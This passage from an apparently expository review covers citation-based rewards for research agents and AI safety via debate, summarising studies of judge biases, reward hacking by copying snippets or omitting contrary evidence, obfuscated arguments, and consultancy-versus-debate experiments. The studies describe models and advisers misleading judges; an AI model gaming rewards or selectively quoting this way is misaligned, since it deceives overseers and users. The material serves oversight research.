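In the last row, giving the same credit for citations in wrong answers left the policy less accurate than before reinforcement learning on all four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues explain that training then reinforced some wrong answers, especially early on. Suppose one of eight attempts is correct and earns 1, one is wrong but has the best citations and earns 0.3, and the other six earn nothing. The well-cited wrong answer scores above the average of about 0.16, so the algorithm makes it more probable. These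 results come from one small model, but they show that a reward for support can do harm when nothing else in the reward checks whether the answer is true.

CaRR needs questions with a known answer and a built-in structure. Its questions came from DeepDive, an open dataset generated automatically from networks of linked facts. Many questions people ask deep research agents have neither a known answer nor a built-in structure. Models trained with CaRR did write better-rated reports on open questions, but the ratings covered comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, with no separate score for truth.

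### What each judge receives

| Judge | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's raters | The conversation and four replies, two of them with a fragment | The rest of each page |
| DR Tulu's citation judge | Each claim and its cited snippets | Retrieved text that the report doesn't cite |
| DR Tulu's rubric judge | The question, the report and one criterion | The text of any source |
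| CaRR's evidence judge | Text that the agent retrieved from pages it cites | Text from pages it doesn't cite |

CaRR's judge sees the most of the cited pages, since it receives the search snippets, the opened text and the results of keyword searches within each page. If the agent opened the hospital's page and cited it, the later paragraph would probably reach the judge. But the judge's task is to decide whether the text supports a given fact, and the agent can keep a contrary page from the judge by not citing it. CaRR's questions have known answers, which provides some protection, because an agent that ignores contrary evidence will often be wrong and receive no reward.

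### Fake references and inflated scores

A judge with no access to the sources may give credit for the mere appearance of evidence. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of research on model judges, calls this authority bias, the tendency to be "swayed by references to authoritative sources". *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), another survey, lists biases that model judges share, including preferences for answers that look authoritative, are longer, or are better formatted.

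*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested model judges directly and found that they favoured answers with citations even when the citations were fake. The judges date from the time of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The researchers suggest using the judge's instructions to warn it about particular biases and having it reason step by step. Human users were no better in Search Arena, where irrelevant citations won almost as many votes as supporting ones.

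DR Tulu's reward checks whether cited snippets exist, which deals with invented references more directly. But the separate rubric judge could still score a report higher because it has many citations. Shao and colleagues argue that narrow criteria leave a judge less room for bias. In one comparison, they trained with a single general rubric that asked for a comprehensive, thorough, factual and coherent report. After 500 steps, the policy's average score was almost unchanged at 54.8, while criteria based on searches raised it to 56.7. They did not test whether the reports' references influenced either judge.

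Policies can also exploit rewards that do compare claims with sources, because the safest way to make a claim match a snippet is to copy it. Shao and colleagues describe copying retrieved text to raise citation precision as an example of reward hacking that their added criteria can penalise, but they don't report how common it was. As with Bing Chat, a report made of copied sentences could have accurate citations without answering the question.

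Without CaRR's check for a connecting chain, the agent learned to document facts that had nothing to do with its answer. In the architect example, it could find some teacher who founded some school and earn credit without showing that its architect ever studied there. The fourth row of the accuracy table shows the resulting loss of accuracy. The researchers also count at most 20 cited pages per response, so that an agent can't raise its score by citing everything it found.

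DR Tulu reports that the versions with the highest training reward were not always the best on outside benchmarks. It suggests that the training tasks and criteria may have differed too much from those of the benchmarks, and that the models may have learned the preferences of the particular judge used in training.

### Audits of finished systems

Finished systems often cite sources inaccurately. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audited generative search engines and deep research agents by splitting each answer into statements and recording, for each statement, which sources were cited and which supported it. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems, and large fractions of the statements had no support. The deep research versions were less overconfident, and some cited sources thoroughly.

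The benchmark results for DR Tulu are a second audit, covering 100 questions about the scientific literature. Precision measures how well citations match the claims they accompany, and recall measures how many claims have the support they need. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged both.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 47.3% | 37.6% |
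| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 68.5% | 29.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4% | 81.2% |
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |

The last two rows compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so that training caused the improvement between them. The differences between companies' systems could have many causes. For example, OpenAI's system gave only web addresses, so the researchers had to download the pages, and any page that didn't load properly could have lowered the system's score. DR Tulu had also trained on a very similar measure, although with a different judge.

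Venkit and colleagues found that the deep research agents were also highly one-sided on debated questions. A report can be one-sided even if all its citations are accurate. The finding doesn't show that training on ratings or citation rewards caused the bias, which could instead come from the question or the search results, as with WebGPT.

A model can cite a document that supports its answer without having used that document to produce the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. For example, a model can write from memory that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then cite a page that supports the statement. They call this post-rationalisation, and in their experiment up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

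For a simple fact like this one, the reader loses little, because the page still confirms the answer. On a disputed question, an unfaithful citation is weaker evidence than it looks. If the model chose its answer first and then searched for a page that agreed, it was like the policy with 20 passages, which could find support for almost any claim. If it had read the pages first, contrary ones might have changed its answer. Citation accuracy is the same in both cases, but one way to tell them apart is to replace the cited passage with one that contradicts it and see whether the answer changes.

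### Measuring what a report leaves out

Citation recall measures how many of a report's claims have support, not how much of the relevant evidence the report includes, so the name can be misleading. Two reports that make the same claims and cite the same text get the same score, even if one writer had read five studies that contradict those claims.

Leaving out contrary evidence can even raise the score. Suppose a report makes ten claims and nine are fully supported. The tenth describes a study with contrary findings, but its snippet only partly supports the description. Under DR Tulu's formula, the tenth claim scores 0.67 and the citation reward is 0.98. Deleting the claim raises the reward to 1. The policy could also reach 1 by finding a better snippet for the contrary study, but deletion is easier.

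To detect an omission, a judge needs a list of the evidence that the report could have included, which could come from the agent's own search record. Suppose the agent opened seven relevant pages that supported its conclusion and five that contradicted it, and its report mentions six of the supporting pages (86%) and one of the contradicting pages (20%). A short report has to omit some pages, but a gap this large suggests that the agent selected them by which side they took. A fair summary could still show some gap if the contradicting pages were weaker or repeated one another, so the judge would also have to weigh the pages' quality.

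An agent could pass this test by never opening pages that might disagree. A second list, from a search that the agent doesn't control, would reveal this. The criteria that DR Tulu's developers wrote from their own searches come close to such a list, although nobody designed them to balance the two sides. In a separate test on 47 questions about genetic diseases, the same researchers gave credit to reports that described how their sources relate, such as whether one builds on or contradicts another. But one such statement was enough, so a report could pass by comparing two studies that agree.

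Measuring both gaps before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training made the agent more selective. Shao and colleagues released their models, data and code, so other researchers could run this test on DR Tulu.

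## Quote-supported answering as a debate with one side missing

A second search can reveal what a report leaves out, but someone still has to compare its results with the report. Another approach is to train a second model and reward it for pointing out what the first one omitted. This is part of the idea behind debate, a training method for questions that are too hard for a person to judge alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it more than three years before WebGPT.

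### Two players and a judge

Two models see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both players may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. The debate is only needed during training, and afterwards a user can simply ask one model for its answer.

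In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have changed their mind after every statement, so the debate should continue until neither player has a reply that would change it again. If both players are strong, each has picked the best reply available, so their one line of argument is evidence about all the others they could have raised, such as beaches or prices.

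The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. The claim is plausible when an argument needs all of its steps, because a liar then has to defend every step against an opponent who only has to refute one.

They also give a mathematical analogy. Let H(q, x) be the judge's verdict on question q after seeing evidence x. With one player, the answer wins if

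there is an x for which H(q, x) = yes

With an opponent who can reply with y, it wins only if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Each further round of debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. If the judge is a fast algorithm and both players are perfect, one player can settle any question in NP, the class of questions whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies a proof. Two players debating can settle any question in PSPACE, which covers whatever a computer can work out with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes, and is believed to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues don't expect real models to reach that limit.

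### A test with pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that was given only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole picture. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. As with verbatim quotes, a player couldn't lie about a pixel but could choose which pixels to reveal in order to mislead.

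The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures, although the liar could try all nine false digits on each picture and needed only one to succeed. In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge picked any wrong digit. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time, and this is the fairer figure to compare with 59.4%.

This is evidence that two opposed selections can be more useful than a random one, at least when the players are search programs with full access to the judge. No player chose all six pixels in any condition, so the experiment doesn't measure what a judge loses when the opponent is missing.

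Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules didn't allow it. GopherCite had a similar problem with true answers that no page states, as in the Red Bull question.

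### The player that WebGPT and GopherCite left out

Quote-supported training has the same judge as debate and the same reward for convincing it, but only the first of the two formulas applies. The policy needs a quote that convinces the rater, and no other model is rewarded for objecting to that quote.

WebGPT's and GopherCite's raters compared two answers at a time, but neither answer was written in reply to the other or rewarded for exposing the other's faults. If both repeated the same myth, the rater could only choose the better-supported version.

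In the carrot example, an opponent could open the same hospital page and quote the paragraph that the policy left out. The rater would need only a few more seconds to read it, and the policy would lose. After enough such losses, training should favour the correct answer from the start.

Both teams suggested adding such an opponent. Nakano and colleagues described this as a simple case of recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification, because the model helps evaluate itself. Menick and colleagues suggested that debate could also help raters judge whether a source is reliable. They expected debate to help less on contested questions. An opponent can point out that a claim is disputed, but they thought a proper solution would also need dedicated research into the social side of the problem.

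### When the opponent finds nothing

Negative claims, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher, can be easier to support in a debate. Menick and colleagues point out that such a claim counts as supported if the opponent fails to produce a counterexample.

An opponent's failure to find a counterexample is stronger evidence when the opponent is good at finding them. Suppose a negative claim is equally likely to be true or false. If the opponent would find a counterexample 90% of the time when one exists, its failure should raise the rater's confidence in the claim to 91%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the rater's confidence should rise only to 56%. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment faced the same difficulty when they searched for errors in GPT-4's answers and found none.

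Statistical claims need more than this. Menick and colleagues give the example "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". A single article can't support or refute this claim, whether or not it contains the word, so the two sides could trade examples indefinitely.

Irving and colleagues describe a method for counting that would work here. Suppose there are 60,000 articles about plants and the policy claims that 9,000 of them contain the word. The policy must also give a count for each half of the alphabetical list. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The policy then splits that half, and so on. After 16 splits a single article is left, and the rater searches it for the word. The rater only has to add two numbers at each split and check one article. But the debate has to be this long even for a simple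 average, and the opponent must be able to tell which half is wrong.

### Five passages a side

The earlier example, in which each of 20 passages is right about the claim with probability 0.8, can illustrate how much an opponent helps. The policy may show up to five passages that support the claim, and an opponent may now show up to five that contradict it.

A naive rater agrees with whichever side shows more passages. When only the policy shows passages, this rater accepts almost every claim, true or false, and so is correct about 51% of the time.

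If there is an opponent and the claim is true, the policy almost certainly has its five passages, while the opponent has five only 37% of the time. When both have five, the rater sees a tie and has to guess. In the other 63% of cases, the policy shows more passages and the rater correctly accepts the claim. For false claims the two sides' odds are swapped, so the rater is right 63% of the time plus half of 37%, or about 81%.

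A sceptical rater knows that the policy would have shown five passages if it had them. When only the policy presents evidence, this rater accepts a claim with five passages and rejects one with fewer. They are right about almost all the true claims and 63% of the false ones, which also averages about 81%. Adding an opponent doesn't change that average, because the rater still has to guess when the two sides tie.

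| Passages allowed per side | Naive rater, policy only | Naive rater, with opponent | Sceptical rater, with or without opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 51% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 51% | 81% | 81% |
| 8 | 51% | 98% | 98% |

In this model, the opponent protects naive raters. It doesn't make sceptical raters more accurate, but it does show them which of their verdicts are guesses. Without an opponent, sceptical raters are only 73% confident in each claim they accept. With one, they are almost certain of 63% of their verdicts and know that the rest have even odds of being right. A developer could leave those uncertain verdicts out of the training data.

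The lack of an opponent has a large effect on training if raters are naive. They approve true claims about one percentage point more often than false ones when there is no opponent, and 63 points more often when there is one. Without an opponent, the policy therefore gains almost nothing by being right.

### Competition between interested parties

Economists reached a similar conclusion long before debate was proposed for AI. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and what the parties want. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce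 or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's restatement, the central condition is that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

Debate's zero-sum reward is meant to meet this condition, because whenever one player's answer is false, the other gains by showing it. Ordinary competition often doesn't meet it. For example, two companies that sell the same memory supplement compete for customers, but both lose if customers hear about the failed trials. Using an economic model of such markets, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, found that neither competition nor the presence of sophisticated buyers necessarily protects naive buyers. Adding a second model therefore isn't enough if it earns its reward in the same way as the first.

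Real raters are probably somewhere between naive and sceptical, like the receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiment. The best argument for adding an opponent is that a naive rater can then match the accuracy of the sceptical rater in the table just by counting, whereas the sceptical rater also has to know the size of the pool.

### Good quotes on both sides

Counting passages helps only if one side runs out of them. If 50 passages discuss the claim and each side may still show only five, both sides can reach that limit about 98% of the time, so the naive rater is right only 51% of the time, even with an opponent. Either both sides need a higher limit, or the rater needs a way to compare the passages' quality as well as their number.

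An opponent also has trouble when the other side makes only true statements. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that were misleading together. The rules required the honest debater to pick one claim and challenge it, but no single claim was wrong. Selective quotation misleads in the same way. To fix this, they added a question about which answer was better given everything said in that round, and the debaters could argue over that too.

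The reverse problem arises when a sound conclusion depends on many weak pieces of evidence. A player can win a debate by refuting one point, which suits a proof but not a body of research where one bad study out of 20 changes little. Irving and colleagues suggested that players state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other player has overstated their confidence in it. They expected judges to find such debates difficult.

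A judge may also favour the better speaker. Suppose the policy always writes more convincingly than the other side, and the rater in the 20-passage example settles every tie in its favour. Overall accuracy stays at 81%, but the rater now accepts 37% of false claims, up from 19% when they guessed. Irving and colleagues want the two players to be roughly equal in strength, which developers can arrange by using the same model for both. But the two copies would still share gaps in their knowledge. If neither knows that anyone tried to replicate the memory supplement trial, neither will mention it.

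Some judges won't accept the better argument, whichever side makes it. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, or giving more weight to people who do well on independent tests of judgement. They also describe how training could go wrong even with good judges. Once both players have learned to be honest, they may lose the ability to point out lies, and a player that starts lying again would win for a while.

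### Errors that nobody can find

In the worst case, the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long that is known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and offers two supporting claims:

1. It has no prime factor smaller than X.
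2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater can run a quick test which proves that the number has factors, so at least one of the claims must be false. But the honest debater can't say which one without knowing something about the factors, and no known method can find them. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the claims into narrower ranges, almost every range the judge looks at will contain no factor.

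Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They were more worried about their debates on physics questions, where dishonest debaters could build similar arguments for every question they had studied. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true even if the main answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. Eventually the argument contains several false assumptions, and neither debater knows which they are.

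A long argument with a hidden mistake looks to the judge much like an honest one. Honest arguments about physics were also long, and some ran to around 30 steps before the debaters were halfway through. In both cases one debater says the argument is sound and the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random will find the mistake 2% of the time.

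Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely on an argument only if it is short enough to check, or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn it. GopherCite's answers are short enough to check, since each is one claim with one quote and there are few places where an error could go unnoticed. A report from a deep research agent has many more such places, because it contains dozens of citations and conclusions that build on one another.

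### Asking the opponent for probabilities

One way to prevent obfuscation is to stop splitting arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest player can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest player uses exponentially more. But the players have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, which gives up much of what makes debate attractive for long answers.

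*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but gives the opponent an easier job. One player, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the error. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the game continues with that one. In the last round, a person judges whether the remaining subclaim is true. The prover gains the difference between that verdict and the estimate if it named the right direction, and loses it otherwise. In earlier rounds, it can gain smaller rewards by showing that the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent with one another.

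Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can reject the conclusion and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the person finds the subclaim true and the prover gains 0.1; otherwise, the prover loses 0.9. On average the prover gains nothing, so it no longer benefits from hiding the error. If the prover knew that all ten subclaims were true, it would gain 0.1 every time.

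Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that some estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover, even when the dishonest argument is obfuscated.

In a suitable argument, the prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. In the paper's definition, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has a 5% chance of error, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong,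 even if the errors tend to occur together. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too fragile, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when the subclaims depend on imprecise human judgements.

The bound on the estimator's computation also grows by a factor of more than eight with each extra subclaim per step, so a step can have only a few. The reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the splitting. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096 of the most it could earn in the last round, and training would have to detect a difference that small. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. No experiment has yet shown that trained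 models would behave this way.

The proof also assumes that the person in the last round judges correctly. If the last subclaim is "the hospital's website says that carrots are good for the eyes", a rater who sees the quoted sentence will correctly call it true, and the missing paragraph is never considered. The argument would need another subclaim, such as "nothing else on the page changes the answer". The estimator could then give that subclaim a low probability, and disputing the estimate could benefit the prover only if the rater read the page and found nothing that changed the answer.

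## Experiments comparing one adviser with two opposed ones

Researchers have tested simpler kinds of debate than the prover–estimator protocol, using both people and language models. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues for the other. Of the setups tested, consultancy is the closest to a model supplying evidence for its own ratings, because the adviser decides what the judge sees and succeeds when the judge agrees.

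Many of these experiments use QuALITY, the reading questions from Wen and colleagues' experiment, again with one right and one wrong option per question. The studies differ in who advises and who judges, but most importantly in how much of the story the judge can read.

### Judges who could open the story

Two experiments from 2022 found no benefit from reading arguments for both answers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for right and wrong answers, supporting each argument with up to three short passages from the story. The researchers then gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to answer each question. The crowdworkers could always open the story. On some questions they also saw the passages for both answers, and on others they saw both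 the passages and the arguments.

About half of the questions had a wrong option that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had judged the best decoy. On these, crowdworkers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages, and 71.7% with the passages and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of respondents said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

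Because these writers had not replied to one another, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a counter-argument to each argument. They gave 16 high-performing judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges with only the story and passages answered correctly 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were correct 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not significant.

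Neither experiment included consultancy, so they can't show whether two advisers are better than one. They do suggest that arguments add little when judges have the source and some well-chosen passages from it.

### Judges who saw only what the advisers quoted

Later experiments hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people at New York University act as advisers and judges, 12 of them from its debate team. The advisers could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. In debates, two advisers defended opposing answers. In consultancies, a single adviser defended a randomly chosen answer, with twice as much space to write and quote. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The researchers left out questions that one or two sentences from the story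 could settle.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as advisers. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model picked the most persuasive. Software marked quotes that matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only those. The one-adviser and two-adviser protocols both ran for three rounds with the same overall word limit.

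| Advisers | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | A language model | 54% | 76% |

In both studies, human judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The difference was only just significant when the advisers were human (p = 0.04) and clearer when they were GPT-4-Turbo and judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001). Debate also made judges better at recognizing when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues dropped verdicts that human judges gave with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them.

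But consultancy helped too. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time without an adviser and 78% of the time with a consultant, even though the consultant defended the wrong answer in half of the cases. One-sided evidence can therefore be much better than none when the judge has no other information.

The human consultants fooled judges partly by withholding evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts in these consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges made more mistakes in consultancies than in debates even though consultants revealed more of the story, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5% for the two debaters together. Consultancies also lasted longer, averaging four rounds compared with 2.7 for debates.

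Debates went wrong for different reasons. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. Khan and colleagues also found that errors most often came from weak arguments by the honest debater, who had usually picked poor quotes.

Debate had no advantage in the GPT-4 row, probably because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Consultancy is safest when the adviser is bad at defending wrong answers, and developers can't count on that as models improve.

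Khan and colleagues also tested the value of checking quotes. In both debate and consultancy, their model judge was most accurate when advisers could supply only verified quotes, less accurate when they could add arguments, and least accurate when they could only argue. Without verified quotes, an adviser defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not detect it. GopherCite's exact matching prevents this.

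### What happens as advisers become more persuasive

Training an adviser to convince the judge makes it more persuasive, so a protocol needs to keep working as advisers become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness by using different language models, changing how many arguments each wrote for a model to choose from, and having some revise their arguments after criticism. They rated 20 debaters in a tournament using Elo ratings, which apply the Bradley–Terry formula on the scale used in chess. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, but in consultancy they became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

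Selection improved the consultants' arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. By the best-of-n formula, choosing from 16 arguments moves each argument only about 1.8 nats from the original model, so fairly mild selection was enough to make consultancy less reliable.

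Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and trained the advisers. They started with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and taught it to imitate the transcripts from the two earlier studies. It then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both. A speech's reward r was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side at the end. Training moved the model towards preferring the first speech over the second with probability

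P = σ(γ · (r₁ − r₂))

where γ was 7 for debate. If the first speech led to 70% confidence and the second to 50%, the target was 80%. The reward did not depend on which answer was right.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on people's verdicts from the same two studies. Without this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The judge could not read the story, and software verified the quotes.

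Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultancy training raised the judge's rate of agreement with the consultant from 36% to about half, but did not make the judge more accurate. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words than before training, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this decline was barely significant. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated their first.

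The consultants also seemed to learn what appealed to one particular judge. When the researchers replaced that judge with GPT-4o, which had no special training, the correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants.

To find out why debate worked better, Arnesen and colleagues gave the judge the consultants' arguments in two other ways. All the consultants had the same training, and none could see the arguments for the other answer.

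| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points of difference in accuracy between one consultant and a debate came from giving the judge a case for each answer. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. The theory of debate relies on opponents exposing each other's mistakes, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that this affected the verdicts. The transcripts contained rebuttals, but the judge didn't seem to benefit from them.

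This result is encouraging for ordinary comparisons between answers that cite references. When a policy's two answers disagree and each includes quotes, a rater sees something like two consultants side by side. Developers could choose such pairs, which would be simpler than training a debater.

In preliminary work with one-turn debates, the New York University group found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled. But the same improvement appeared with pairs of consultants, whether the judge read their arguments separately or together. The published study found no such improvement for consultants, so the evidence that debate's distinctive features help comes from one small model, one judge and one set of stories. Arnesen and colleagues recommend caution because earlier studies had mixed results.

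### When the judge has nothing hidden from it

Hiding the story lets advisers help by quoting what the judge can't read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate still helps without that advantage. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the advice, and four language models of varying strength acted as judges. In three tasks, the advisers had a text that the judge couldn't see, and software verified their quotes. In the other six, the judge and advisers had the same information.

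Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But consultants again argued for the wrong answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues think this probably made consultancy a weak baseline. They therefore also compared debate with a judge answering the question alone.

On the three tasks with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better when they read the text themselves than when they judged a debate about it. Chandna and colleagues found something similar in training, where the policy was much more accurate when the reward model had the whole story. If a judge can read the source, giving it the source may be better than having two advisers quote it.

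On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate made little difference:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (the same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

The gains over an unaided judge therefore came mainly from passing on information that the judge lacked. This makes the experiments limited evidence about using debate to supervise a model that reasons better than its judge. They are better evidence about rating answers with references, because WebGPT's and GopherCite's reward models also couldn't read beyond the quotes.

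Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. In half of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. The Red Bull question could cause the same problem in a debate, since one side could insist that it was about the slogan.

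More skilled debaters still led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found, especially on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Having debaters choose the best of four arguments didn't noticeably help. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for training, because choosing the best of several arguments can stand in for training and takes less compute. They trained no advisers, and they suspect that their judges would have done better with some training in judging debates.

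### Judges who already have an opinion

QuALITY's stories are fiction, so judges rarely have a view before they hear the advisers. Two more recent studies recorded what people believed beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used people's earlier answers to separate the effect of a debate from what they already knew.

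| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| 2026 study, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| 2026 study, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

On the COVID-19 claims, consultancy did the most harm to people who started with mainstream beliefs. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debate. When the consultant disagreed with their existing beliefs, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. A single adviser can therefore talk people out of correct beliefs as well as mislead people who have none. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

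The 2026 results are less certain. The rise after debate was significant (p = 0.028), but people in the debate group began ten points behind the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. The two groups finished about nine points apart. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its own test does not support this (p = 1.0). Weaker AI models acting as judges did not correct their judgements as people did, which is a reason for caution about the studies that used models in place of human judges.

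### Advisers who choose their own answer

In all the consultancies with hidden stories, the researchers decided which answer the consultant would defend. Michael and colleagues designed this assigned consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the policy argues for a wrong answer half the time. This design also keeps the comparison with debate fair, because the judge can't do well by always trusting the consultant.

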